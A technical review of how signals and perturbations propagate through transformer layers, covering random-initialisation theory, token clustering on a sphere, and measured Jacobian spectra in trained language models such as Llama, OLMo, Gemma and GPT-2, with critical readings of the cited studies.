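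Setting χ to 1 fixes only the mean squared singular value, so individual singular values can still vary widely. For example, χ is exactly 1 for 32 wide linear layers with independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/N. The mean squared singular value of their product is also 1, but the largest singular value is about 9.4 and the geometric mean is e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth. If the weight matrices are orthogonal instead, every singular value of the product is 1. Dynamical isometry requires all singular values of the input-output Jacobian to be close to 1. According to Farid's review, Pennington and colleagues (2017) found that it speeds up training further, and it later allowed convolutional networks with 10,000 layers to train.

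### Random transformers and their two exponents

In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) extended this theory to transformers. Their model has single-head attention without a causal mask and a two-layer tanh MLP. A sublayer with function S turns h into α̃h + αS(norm(h)), where α̃² = 1 − α², whereas a standard transformer keeps α̃ = 1. Attention and the MLP have separate strengths, α_A and α_M.

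They start with n tokens of equal length, every pair of which has the same cosine c. On average random layers preserve this symmetry, so two numbers, the length and the cosine, describe the whole arrangement. Let s be the variance parameter of the matrix that produces the attention scores, and define

g(s) = [1 + (n − 1) c e^(−s(1−c))] / [1 + (n − 1) e^(−s(1−c))].

Attention outputs then have an expected squared length of d·g(s) and an expected inner product of d·g(sc). The derivation assumes that no single token dominates the softmax.

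Under these formulas, attention strongly reduces the differences between tokens. For 256 tokens with s = 1 and c = 0.9, the outputs have a cosine of about 0.999995. Near c = 1, expanding the formulas gives a new gap 1 − c′ of about s(n − 1)/n² · (1 − c)³. Each layer in a stack of pure attention thus roughly cubes the gap, which in this example is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ after a second layer. This agrees with the proof by Dong and colleagues (2021) that pure attention loses rank doubly exponentially with depth. Eventually all tokens point along one line, a failure called rank collapse. But Cowsik and colleagues also find that the output keeps a high rank if s is large enough for attention to pick out individual tokens instead of averaging them.

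A skip connection slows the collapse considerably. With α_A² = 1/8, one attention sublayer raises a cosine of 0.5 to only 0.53. Near full alignment, attention adds nearly the same vector to both tokens, so the squared distance between them is multiplied by α̃_A² = 7/8. The MLP can then push the tokens apart if its weights are large enough.

The phase depends on whether the MLP pushes tokens apart more strongly than attention pulls them together. When α_A² = α_M² = 1/8, the tokens collapse onto one line for σ_w below about 2. For larger σ_w the collapsed state is unstable, and the tokens settle at equal, nonzero angles to one another. Simulations with 16 layers, 256 tokens and d = 64 closely followed the theory at σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 5. The angle exponent λ_a is the logarithmic growth rate of 1 − c per layer near full alignment. It is negative in the collapsed phase and positive in the chaotic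 phase. At λ_a = 0, 1 − c shrinks only as 1/L over L layers, instead of exponentially.

The gradient exponent λ_g describes the growth of the squared norm of the full input-output Jacobian. Cowsik and colleagues calculate it near the collapsed state. Multiplying out their formula gives an expected squared norm of

d(n − 1) a^L + d b^L,  with a = α̃_A² m and b = (α̃_A² + α_A² d/q) m,

where q is the squared length of a token and m is the factor by which the MLP sublayer multiplies a squared perturbation. The factor a applies to perturbations that change the differences between tokens, which attention averages away. The factor b applies to a shift common to all tokens, which attention passes on. This explains why the two exponents differ in a transformer but have the same boundary in a plain network.

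Cowsik and colleagues count four phases, one for each combination of order or chaos with vanishing or exploding gradients. But b is never smaller than a, so this formula rules out chaos with vanishing gradients. Under the formula, for many layers, both exponents approach zero together only as α_A goes to zero. This limit is consistent with the common practice of scaling α as 1/√L, since a and b then differ from one by order 1/L and the total growth over L layers stays bounded.

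In simulations, the angle exponent agreed well with theory across the settings they tried. The gradient exponent agreed less well when attention was strong, where the estimates were also noisiest. They report that the two exponents, computed before training, predict the final test loss well, and that the loss is lowest only where both are zero. They call this condition necessary and sufficient, but they support the claim with experiments rather than a proof. The claim also concerns how well the initial weights suit training, and provides little information about the trained model's Jacobians.

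A standard transformer with α̃ = 1 lacks the fixed point this analysis relies on. At initialisation, the squared length of its hidden states grows roughly in proportion to depth, so each layer's relative effect falls as 1/l. Angles therefore change as a power of depth rather than exponentially, and early layers matter more than late ones. The theory can be checked on an actual language-model architecture using the untrained OLMo checkpoint in the next section. The exponents measured over Pythia's training show how training changes the starting values, and are discussed under comparisons across layers.

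### Attention as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, keep every token on a sphere of radius one, a simplified form of normalisation. Token i moves according to

dx_i/dt = P_i Σ_j a_ij V x_j,  with a_ij = e^(β⟨Qx_i, Kx_j⟩) / Σ_k e^(β⟨Qx_i, Kx_k⟩).

Q, K and V are the query, key and value matrices, and β sets how sharply attention concentrates. P_i removes the component along x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere. Continuous time t replaces the layer number, and the same three matrices apply at every t.

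If all three matrices are the identity, each token moves towards a weighted average of the others, with most weight on those already close to it. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that tokens cluster as t goes to infinity for broad choices of the matrices, and in the simplest cases they all gather at a single point. In the identity case, an interaction energy, the sum of e^(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) over all pairs, rises throughout because it grows as tokens approach each other. Geshkovski and colleagues later proved (2024) that several clusters can be metastable, meaning that they persist for an exponentially long time before they merge.

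In two dimensions each token is an angle ψ_i on a circle. Taking the component of x_j along the tangent at x_i turns the identity case into

dψ_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij sin(ψ_j − ψ_i),

where a_ij is proportional to e^(β cos(ψ_j − ψ_i)). At β = 0 all the weights equal 1/n, and the result is the Kuramoto model of coupled oscillators with identical natural frequencies, a standard description of metronomes that synchronise on a shared board. Such oscillators synchronise from almost every starting arrangement.

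Two tokens are enough to show why clusters last so long. The angle θ between them follows

dθ/dt = −2 sin θ / (1 + e^(β(1−cos θ))).

At β = 0, tokens that start at right angles come within one degree of each other after 4.7 units of time. At β = 5 they need about 20 units, and at β = 9 about 470. When attention is sharper, each token gives distant tokens so little weight that it hardly moves at first. A model with a few dozen layers could therefore finish with separate clusters that, according to the infinite-time theorem, would eventually merge.

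A real model covers more of this time when its updates are larger. In a pre-norm transformer, a sublayer output that is one-tenth as long as the hidden state and perpendicular to it turns the state by about six degrees. If attention made updates of this size in each of 32 layers, the stack would cover roughly three units of time on the sphere. Two perpendicular tokens would take longer than that to meet, even at β = 0. If the hidden state grows while the updates do not, the later layers cover even less time.

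### What changes with trained weights

Farid compared the circle model with GPT-2, a 12-block language model from OpenAI. The measure of alignment, ρ, is the length of the average of the tokens' unit vectors. It equals 1 when all tokens point the same way and 1/√n when n tokens are mutually perpendicular. Over 20 prompts, ρ rose from 0.19 to 0.80 through the blocks when the weights were random. With trained weights, ρ was already 0.81 at the input to the first block and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 thereafter.

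The rise with random weights agrees with the circle model but only weakly supports the model's mechanism. In the circle model, tokens move towards their average only if V is the identity or something like it. A random V instead sends that average in an unrelated direction. The tokens still align because attention adds nearly the same vector to all of them, as in the calculation by Cowsik and colleagues.

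A high ρ in the trained model also does not mean that its tokens have merged. Suppose each token is the sum of a shared vector of length 0.8 and an individual vector of length 0.6, with the individual vectors perpendicular to the shared one and to each other. With many tokens, ρ is about 0.8, although every token remains distinct. Farid suggests that learned weights and MLPs may act like differences in the oscillators' natural frequencies, which oppose synchronisation, but has not tested this.

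*Part 1* of a series on token clusters on the LessWrong forum describes experiments on more models: the GPT-2 family, BERT and ALBERT. ALBERT applies one block repeatedly, so it comes closer to the theory's unchanging weights. The prompts range from two short sentences to passages of about 500 tokens, including French prose, Python code and LaTeX. For each layer, the post reports the fraction of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

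| Model | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 12 layers | reaches 0.87–0.97 | no control |
| GPT-2 large, 36 layers | about 0.01–0.16 | about 0.75 |
| ALBERT base, usual 12 iterations | about 0 | 1.0 by the third iteration or so |
| ALBERT base, extended depth | about 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT xlarge, 48 iterations | below 0.30 | no control |

*Part 1* concludes that the architecture drives tokens together and that training counteracts this. The results for GPT-2 large and ALBERT base support the conclusion, since each trained model is compared directly with a random-weight control. The evidence does not extend to GPT-2 small. The experiments include no such control for it, and its tokens align more after training than those of GPT-2 large with random weights. In Farid's data, the random and trained versions of the 12-block model end at similar levels of alignment.

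ALBERT base matches the clustering theorem most closely. In the trained model, tokens collapse to nearly one direction, but only when the block runs for many more iterations than the usual 12. After 12 iterations the tokens have barely begun to cluster by this measure, so the theorem's long-time limit does not describe the model as it is normally used.

The evidence for long-lived intermediate clusters is mixed. *Part 1* finds runs of layers over which the tokens' similarities and nearest neighbours stay nearly constant, and the stable groups mostly contain different words rather than repetitions of one word. However, two tokens are enough to form a cluster under the clustering algorithm, and full collapse also meets the main criterion for a stable run. For a 48-iteration run of ALBERT base on a Wikipedia paragraph, the post reports about 287 cluster histories, lasting only about five layers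 on average. This looks more like frequent reorganisation than a few clusters surviving most of the depth.

The interaction energy gives clearer evidence against the idealised model. It failed to rise steadily in every experiment with trained weights, while random weights generally produced the predicted increase. So trained layers do not simply keep pulling tokens together, and several features missing from the model could explain this. A learned V can attract tokens along some directions and repel them along others; with V equal to minus the identity, every token would move away from its weighted average. The MLP, which the sphere model omits, can separate tokens, as it does in the random theory. A causal mask also changes the motion, because the first token can attend only to itself. With identity weights, that token stays fixed and attracts the later ones.

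### When a stack approximates a differential equation

The sphere model also assumes continuous time, which a finite stack approaches only under certain conditions. In a stack of L layers, each layer computes h(l+1) = h(l) + s·f(h(l), θ_l), where θ_l is the weights of layer l and s is the scale of the update. If f is smooth, s = 1/L, and the weights of neighbouring layers differ by an amount of order 1/L, then the stack is Euler's method with step size 1/L, and the distance between its hidden states and the solution of a differential equation shrinks in proportion to 1/L.

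Independent random weights give a different limit, because the layers' updates point in unrelated directions and add up like the steps of a random walk. Over 100 layers, updates of length 0.01 add up to a length of 1 if they are parallel but only about 0.1 if they are independent. In the independent case, s = 1/L makes the total effect vanish as depth grows. An effect of constant size requires s = 1/√L, and the limit is then a stochastic differential equation, in which noise drives the state, instead of an ordinary one. A transformer initialised this way therefore does not start out approximating a smooth flow. The 1/√L scaling also keeps both of Cowsik and colleagues' exponents near zero.

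Training could change this by making neighbouring layers more similar. Establishing a limit would require a family of trained models of increasing depth. As depth grows, the updates should become smaller and neighbouring updates should become nearly parallel. With a single model, we can only check whether its own steps are small and vary smoothly. Tong and colleagues plotted attention-weight eigenvalues against depth and found no clear pattern in ordinary transformers, which is evidence against smooth variation. Farid notes that several methods for stabilising training amount to choosing a smaller step, either by scaling down the sublayers at initialisation or by moving the normalisation inside them. However, a smaller step alone is not enough, because independent layers with small updates still produce a random walk.

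## Measured spectra of single layers in trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts provide the fullest set of single-layer spectra for trained language models. They computed the Jacobian of every block in the open models Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B (42 layers, d = 2,560). For OLMo, they used checkpoints from step 0 (random weights), step 471,000 and step 1,413,814 (the end of pretraining).

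For each configuration, they ran 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded the last token's hidden state at the input of every block. Each Jacobian describes that token without its context. The eigenvalues and self-alignment, and presumably the Henrici departure, come from the mean of a layer's 1,000 Jacobians, while the condition numbers are medians over the individual Jacobians. They took the passages in dataset order, so many probably come from the same articles.

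### Three regimes in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts divide Llama's 32 layers into three groups.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Layers 0–4 | Layers 5–19 | Layers 20–31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | about 10⁶ | 10² to 10³ | 10⁵ to 10⁶ |
| Mean self-alignment | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 |

From layer 2 to layer 29, self-alignment rises from 0.04 to 0.70, while the Henrici departure falls from 0.91 to 0.47 and ‖R‖/‖J‖ falls from 0.963 to 0.518.

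The condition number follows a different pattern because it depends mostly on the smallest singular value. In all the trained models, the largest singular value changes comparatively little over the middle and late layers, while the smallest collapses at both ends of the stack. A single direction out of 4,096 can cause this collapse. If R sends a direction v to −v, then J sends v to zero, even if J is close to the identity in every other direction. A late layer can therefore have a condition number near 10⁶ and still leave most directions almost unchanged. Condition numbers this large are also close to the limit of what float32 can resolve, since its rounding errors have a relative size of about 10⁻⁷. They show that the smallest singular value is tiny but do not determine its size.

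In the middle layers, only 17–30% of the mean Jacobian's eigenvalues exceed one in magnitude. If R's eigenvalues were spread symmetrically around zero, so that every μ had a partner −μ, the fraction would be at least half. J would then have the eigenvalues 1 + μ and 1 − μ, whose squared magnitudes add up to 2 + 2|μ|², so at least one of each pair would lie outside the unit circle. The lower measured fraction implies that R's eigenvalues lean towards negative real parts, as they would if these layers tended to subtract a little of their input. Averaging over inputs is unlikely to have produced this lean, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its trace, and the trace of a mean matrix is the mean of the traces.

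Thakur and Khoury (2026) report similar evidence from GPT-2's weights in *Training Leaves Traces*. As part of a test for whether two models descend from the same trained weights, they multiplied the two weight matrices of each MLP, leaving out the nonlinear function between them. The product had a negative trace in 86% of blocks on average across four sizes of GPT-2. The inference is less secure for Llama because Fernando and Guitchounts give inconsistent figures. Their review of related work puts the expanding fraction at 33–61% over the layers.

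### Complex eigenvalues in a random matrix

About 98% of the mean Jacobian's eigenvalues come in complex conjugate pairs at every layer of every model tested. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers "route information through coupled rotational modes at every depth", but the eigenvalues of a large real matrix of random numbers are also almost all complex.

Edelman, Kostlan and Shub proved that an n × n matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average. That is 51 for n = 4,096, which leaves 98.8% complex, and 40 for Gemma's 2,560 dimensions, which leaves 98.4% complex. The count varies little between random matrices. *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) quotes Forrester and Nagao's formula for the variance, (2 − √2) times the mean, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.5 at n = 4,096.

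The result also does not depend on the Gaussian distribution. Young (2026), in *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix*, proves the same limit for matrices whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Tao and Vu had already extended it to entries whose first four moments match the Gaussian ones. A trained layer does not have independent entries, so these theorems provide a baseline but not a formal test. The 98% complex figure for Llama corresponds to about 82 real eigenvalues, somewhat more than the 51 expected for a random matrix. If the excess is more than rounding, trained layers have slightly fewer complex eigenvalues than random matrices.

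The skip connection does not change the number of complex eigenvalues. As Jaca and colleagues note, adding the identity only shifts each eigenvalue by 1, which cannot make a complex eigenvalue real. For example, let J = I + 0.001G, where G is a random matrix scaled so that its eigenvalues fill the unit disc. This J hardly changes any vector, yet 98.8% of its eigenvalues are complex. A typical one is near 1 + 0.001i, which rotates vectors in its plane by 0.06 degrees. In Llama, the percentage of complex eigenvalues is also the same at layers 2 and 29, although the other measures differ widely between them.

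Detecting learned rotation would require comparing the angles of the eigenvalues with those for a random R of the same norm. Fernando and Guitchounts plot the imaginary parts, which spread widely in the early layers, contract in the middle and spread again in the late layers. But these plots describe the mean matrix, and averaging can hide rotation or create it. Rotations by 60 and −60 degrees average to half the identity, which does not rotate vectors. Conversely, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−2, 0) have only zero eigenvalues, but their mean is a 90-degree rotation.

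### Shear in the sublayers and the identity's growing share

The mean Jacobians of layers 0–4 mostly shear their input, moving it from one set of directions to another, as the matrix A in the first section does. Their Henrici departure reaches 0.91, which means that 83% (0.91²) of the squared norm lies above the diagonal of the Schur form. A rotation would have a departure of 0, so "near-pure rotators", Fernando and Guitchounts's term for these layers, is a poor description of most of what they do. The layers may still turn some vectors, as their complex eigenvalues imply.

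The transient growth of strongly non-normal matrices comes from their nearly parallel eigenvectors. According to *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026), a paper on models that simulate physical systems over many steps, the starting vector has large, nearly canceling components along these eigenvectors. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, −0.01), with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. The vector (0, 1) is 100 times the first eigenvector minus 100 times the second. Applying the matrix once shrinks these coefficients to 50 and −40, but the components no longer cancel, and the result is (10, 0.4).

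The Schur form also separates the contribution of R from that of the skip connection. Since J and R have the same part above the diagonal,

δ(J) = δ(R) · ‖R‖/‖J‖.

If both pairs of figures refer to the same layers, dividing Llama's departures from normality by the norm ratios gives δ(R) = 0.91/0.963 = 0.94 in the early layers and 0.47/0.518 = 0.91 in the late ones. R is therefore about equally far from normal in both, and δ(J) falls almost entirely because R makes up a smaller share of the norm in the late layers. The Gaussian random matrix has a departure of about 0.71, because its eigenvalues are spread evenly over the unit disc and account for half of its squared norm.

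J is nearly symmetric in late layers, while R is asymmetric at every layer, with self-alignment below about 0.20. The late symmetry must therefore come from the identity. Fernando and Guitchounts say the low self-alignment of R rules out this explanation, but they also point out that J's symmetry follows the norm ratio, which supports it. J's near-symmetry is therefore little evidence of what late attention and MLP sublayers compute.

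The norm ratio can be used to estimate the size of R. If R's trace is near zero, ‖J‖² is d + ‖R‖², and the root mean square of R's singular values falls from about 3.6 in the early layers to 0.6 in the late ones. With a negative trace, both figures would be lower. The obvious candidate for the cause of the decline is the growth of the hidden state, which shrinks R in proportion to 1/|h|, though averaging over inputs may also contribute.

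The MLP's own derivative may well grow too. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Jaca and colleagues found that its largest singular value exceeds 1 at every layer and its average stretching exceeds 1 in all but the first few, with both increasing towards the last layers. They found qualitatively identical results in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. But they differentiated the MLP without the normalisation in front of it. A growing MLP derivative is compatible with a shrinking R if the hidden state grows faster than the derivative. The two studies cover different models, so neither tests this.

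It is hard to say how much the single-token design affects these numbers. A block that receives one token at position 0 processes it as it would the first token of a text, which can attend only to itself, but all 1,000 vectors come from the ends of passages. If the early layers of a trained model treat opening tokens differently from later ones, part of the early regime could be a response to this unusual input. Computing the Jacobian for the same tokens in their original contexts would show whether the 0.91 figure still holds.

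### Architecture and training in OLMo

OLMo's step-0 checkpoint has the same architecture and depth as the trained model but random weights, so any property it has cannot be the result of learning. The comparison below averages self-alignment over groups of layers, which for Gemma are layers 0–7, 8–27 and 28–41.

| Configuration | Early | Middle | Late | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, step 0 | 0.635 | 0.951 | 0.979 | layer 0: 0.016 |
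| OLMo, end of pretraining | 0.428 | 0.653 | 0.859 | layer 1: 0.281 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.073 | 0.299 | 0.556 | layer 2: 0.040 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.061 | 0.660 | layer 9: 0.0003 |

Before training, only layer 0 is far from symmetric. Its symmetry score is 0.016, exactly the value that unrelated input and output directions give. Without layer 0, the average for the early layers would be 0.79. From layer 5 on, the Jacobian is close to the identity and its eigenvalues cluster around 1.

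The placement of the normalisation is a likely reason. If OLMo normalises each sublayer's output, as it appears to, every sublayer adds a vector of about the same length. Token embeddings usually start out small, so the vectors added in layer 0 would be much larger than the embeddings, and R would dominate J. Later layers start from a state that already contains those additions, so each new one is smaller relative to the state.

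Training lowers self-alignment in all three groups, most in the middle layers, where it falls by 0.30. It also spreads out the eigenvalues. At step 471,000 they form elliptical clouds, with expanding eigenvalues in the middle layers, and by the end of pretraining they vary widely at every layer. Most of the asymmetry in the early and middle layers therefore comes from training, and the symmetry of the late layers is left over from initialization.

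In their abstract, Fernando and Guitchounts go further and call the gradient from asymmetric early to symmetric late layers "learned rather than architectural". Their averages contradict this, since self-alignment already rises with depth at step 0. In the body of the paper, they more accurately attribute the gradient to training and architecture together. The comparison also rests on one training run of one architecture. Llama normalises the sublayers' inputs, so its Jacobians may look different before training, but they had no untrained Llama or Gemma to check.

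Gemma is the most extreme case in the table. With d = 2,560, two random 64-dimensional subspaces would score 0.025, varying by only about 0.0006. Layer 9 scores about eighty times lower than 0.025, which is too low to be chance. The directions that the layer's mean Jacobian stretches most are almost perfectly perpendicular to those it writes to. In Llama's layer 2, by contrast, low self-alignment could come from unrelated directions. A single checkpoint cannot show whether the separation in Gemma is learned.

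The same three models also provide the products of Jacobians over many layers, whose low effective rank has a section of its own.

### The same questions in GPT-2

Thakur and Khoury compared trained and untrained Jacobians in four sizes of GPT-2. They wanted to know whether training pushes blocks towards dynamical isometry, the state in which all singular values are nearly equal. Their score is

‖JᵀJ/‖J‖² − I/d‖,

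which is zero if J is a rotation or any multiple of one. Training raised it, from 0.025 to 0.297 in the smallest model and from 0.024 to 0.122 in the largest, so it moved the blocks away from isometry.

The square of this score equals 1/PR − 1/d, where PR is the participation ratio of the singular values, so the results can be converted into a count of dominant directions.

| Model | d | Participation ratio, trained | Participation ratio, random weights |
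|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 11 | 520 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 17 | 610 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 40 | 710 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 64 | 830 |

These values are rough. Thakur and Khoury give one score per model, presumably an average over blocks, and the participation ratio of an average score is not the average participation ratio. They do not state which texts they used or how many. Still, rounding or averaging cannot explain a change by a factor of 13 or more in each model. Fernando and Guitchounts report participation ratios between 9 and 1,860 for single layers, a range that includes all four trained values. Both studies therefore find that training concentrates a block's stretching in fewer directions, and their agreement covers two architectures that place the normalisation differently. Thakur and Khoury's score does not measure normality, because it depends only on singular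 values, which can be the same for a shear and a symmetric matrix.

In *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers*, Vo and Tong measured Jacobians in GPT-2 small with the context in place, which fills one gap in the single-token design. They differentiated attention and the MLP separately with respect to the last token, using Shakespeare sentences of up to 100 tokens. Their matrices include the normalisation but exclude the skip connection, so they correspond to R for each sublayer. Over 600 samples, the quantity they call the spectral radius was high in the first and last layers and typically between 15 and 45 in layers 2 to 10.

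Their formula defines this quantity as the largest singular value, not the largest eigenvalue magnitude that "spectral radius" normally means, which could be far smaller. Adding the identity changes the largest singular value by at most 1, so a sublayer with a value of 15 still stretches some perturbation at least 14-fold when the skip connection is included. Strong amplification in single layers is therefore not an artefact of feeding tokens alone.

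GPT-2's profile and Llama's condition number are both U-shaped, but neither replicates the other, because the shape comes from the largest singular value of R in GPT-2 and from the smallest singular value of J in Llama. Llama's largest singular value stays comparatively stable from the middle layers to the end, whereas GPT-2's rises in the last layer.

Vo and Tong also report that the ratio of the second singular value to the first is higher for attention than for the MLP. A high ratio means that the second direction is nearly as strong as the first, so their data suggest that attention's effect is less concentrated than the MLP's. They interpret the result differently, concluding that attention concentrates its effect in fewer directions.

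### Units that bridge communities

Fernando and Guitchounts then examined single coordinates of the hidden state, which they call units. At each depth they correlated the activations of every pair of units over the 1,000 passages, kept the 20 strongest correlations per unit, and divided the resulting network into communities with a clustering algorithm. They found between 6 and 87 communities per layer. A unit's participation coefficient is 1 − Σ_c (k_c/k)², where k_c is the total weight of its connections into community c and k is the total over all communities. It is 0 for a unit whose connections all lie in one community and 0.75 for one that connects equally to four.

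They then compared the tenth of units with the highest participation with the tenth that had the lowest. They measured amplification by the length of a unit's column in J, which is the size of the output change per unit change in that coordinate. At step 0, OLMo showed no significant difference in any layer. Bridging units had significantly longer columns in 14 of 32 layers at step 471,000 and in 24 at the end of pretraining. The median difference in the final model was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation. Llama showed the effect in 16 of 32 layers. In Gemma, bridging units had longer columns in only 4 of 42 layers and shorter ones in 13.

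These counts depend heavily on the clustering method. Fernando and Guitchounts tried three alternatives, with the following numbers of significant layers out of 32.

| Method | OLMo, step 0 | OLMo, step 471,000 | OLMo, final | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden CPM (main method) | 0 | 14 | 24 | 16 |
| Leiden, resolution 2 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Leiden, resolution 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| InfoMap | 0 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

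The increase over OLMo's training is the most dependable part of the finding because it appears with every method. The headline figure of 24 layers is less dependable, and for Llama two of the four methods show almost no effect. Column length in Llama also depends on the normalisation's learned gains, which were not controlled for. The normalisation multiplies coordinate i by its gain before each sublayer, so a large gain lengthens column i of the sublayer's R regardless of the unit's place in the network. Dividing out the gains would show how much of the effect remains.

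Fernando and Guitchounts argue that the type of layer determines whether bridging units have longer or shorter columns than other units. The columns of bridging units are shorter in layers where self-alignment is below about 0.1 and longer where it is above about 0.5. But self-alignment broadly increases with depth in the trained models, so any property that changes with depth would correlate with it across layers.

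In all 32 layers of the untrained OLMo, communities of units capture more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes do, and by a wider margin than in any trained model. Fernando and Guitchounts attribute this to the architecture. But the untrained Jacobian is nearly the identity from layer 5 on, so the result may only mean that communities change little from one block to the next.

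## Measured products of Jacobians: how a perturbation travels to the output

A perturbation in an early layer passes through every later block, so the product of their Jacobians determines its effect on the output. Such products tend to stretch a few directions far more than the rest, even when no single factor does. Suppose each of 32 layers stretches the same direction by 1.2 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. Each layer has an effective rank of almost 4,096, but the product of all 32 stretches that direction by 1.2³², about 342, and has an effective rank of 1.5.

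In this example every layer favours the same direction, but products also concentrate when the layers have nothing to do with one another. For L independent Gaussian matrices of large size d, the effective rank of the product is close to

d · exp(−(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(L + 1))).

For d = 4,096, this gives about 2,480 for one matrix and 187 for a product of 32. Some perturbations happen to have above-average gain in many of the layers, and these gains multiply.

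Skip connections slow this concentration. If each of 32 layers has the Jacobian I + R, where R is random and its singular values have a root mean square of 0.1, the participation ratio of the product is still about 2,500. Strong concentration in a residual network therefore requires another cause, such as larger residual Jacobians, a few dominant singular values within each layer, or layers that stretch related directions.

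### Effective rank from each layer to the last

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians backwards from the last layer, for the same models and texts as in the previous section, and computed the effective rank of the product for each starting layer.

| Configuration | Last layer alone | Full stack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 436 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (42 layers) | – | 5.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B, step 0 | 4,006 | 326 |
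| OLMo 3 7B, end of pretraining | – | 42 |

The effective rank falls most steeply when the product extends into the early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts attribute this to the large eigenvalues there, but the correlation between the largest eigenvalue and the effective rank across Llama's layers is weak (−0.33, p = 0.06).

Training lowers OLMo's full-stack figure by a factor of about eight. Fernando and Guitchounts write that it ends two orders of magnitude below initialisation, but that is true only if one compares the trained full stack (42) with the untrained last layer (4,006).

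The factor of eight is probably too low, because the effective ranks of OLMo's products and all of Llama's figures were computed from only the 512 largest singular values. Discarding the smaller values lowers the effective rank and caps it at 512. The untrained OLMo has a nearly flat spectrum, so its true effective rank could be far above 326. Llama's 436 for the last layer is also close to the cap.

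Truncation also makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. In a second experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied forwards from the first layer and obtained 7.1 instead of 6.7 for Llama and 55.5 instead of 42 for OLMo. The two results agree for Gemma, whose first figure comes from untruncated matrices.

The factors are presumably each layer's mean Jacobian over 1,000 isolated tokens, since the second experiment uses those and gives similar values. Averaging could raise the product's effective rank by bringing each factor closer to the identity, or lower it by favouring the directions that inputs share. The product also omits any effect that passes through other tokens.

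### Scaling the part above the diagonal

Fernando and Guitchounts's second experiment tries to separate the effect of the eigenvalues from that of non-normality. They wrote each layer's mean Jacobian in its Schur form, J = Q(Λ + N)Q*, where Λ holds the eigenvalues, N is the part above the diagonal, and Q is a unitary matrix (the complex counterpart of a rotation) with inverse Q*. They then multiplied N by a number c, left Q and Λ alone, rebuilt every layer as

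J(c) = Q(Λ + cN)Q*,

and recomputed the effective rank of the whole product. For the matrix A of the first section, with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), c = 0 leaves half the identity and c = 2 doubles the corner entry to 20. In general, c = 1 gives the trained Jacobian and c = 0 gives a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues.

They also ran two controls at c = 1, with four random draws each. One replaces N with Gaussian noise of the same norm, and the other keeps Λ and N but replaces each layer's Q with a random unitary matrix.

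| Effective rank of full product | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | Noise for N | Random Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 215.9 | 16.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 349.4 | 305.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 | – | – |

Removing N raises the effective rank about sixfold in each trained model and hardly changes it in the untrained OLMo. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the concentration comes from the trained non-normal part, not from the eigenvalues. That conclusion fits OLMo best, where setting c = 0 almost restores the untrained value. In Llama, the product remains strongly concentrated without N. Its effective rank is then 45, which is about 1% of 4,096 and well below the 187 that unrelated Gaussian matrices would give, though the cap of 512 may explain part of that gap. The eigenvalues and the directions in Q evidently concentrate the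 product considerably on their own.

The noise control shows that the size of N alone does not produce the low rank, but the control changes more than the shape of N. The noise fills the whole matrix, so it also changes the eigenvalues, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe the spectrum as preserved. Gaussian noise also spreads its stretching over thousands of directions, whereas the trained N may concentrate most of it in a few. Noise with the same singular values as N would have shown whether the triangular shape has an effect beyond that of the singular values.

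The random-Q control is easier to interpret. It preserves every layer's eigenvalues, singular values and Henrici departure, and randomises only the layers' relative orientations. With random orientations, the singular values of the product depend only on those of the factors. The control therefore measures how much concentration the layers would produce if their orientations were unrelated.

With random orientations, the control gives Llama an effective rank of 16.5, so the singular values of the individual layers account for most of the collapse. Fernando and Guitchounts attribute the collapse to the triangular shape of N, but under random orientations that shape can matter only through the singular values. For OLMo, the control gives 305, compared with 55.5 for the trained model, so nearly all of its concentration depends on how the layers are oriented relative to one another. One would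 therefore expect OLMo's layers to stretch related directions more than Llama's do, which the next section discusses.

Fernando and Guitchounts also repeated the experiment on R, scaling the upper part of its Schur form by c and then adding the identity back. This is the same calculation as before, because R has the Schur form Q(Λ − I + N)Q*, and adding the identity to the scaled version gives Q(Λ + cN)Q* again. The rise from c = 1 to c = 0 was 7.7-fold for Llama, 5.6-fold for OLMo and 6.7-fold for Gemma, against 6.4, 5.7 and 6.6 before. They took the similarity as evidence that the skip connection does not cause the concentration, but the results would match whatever effect the skip connection had.

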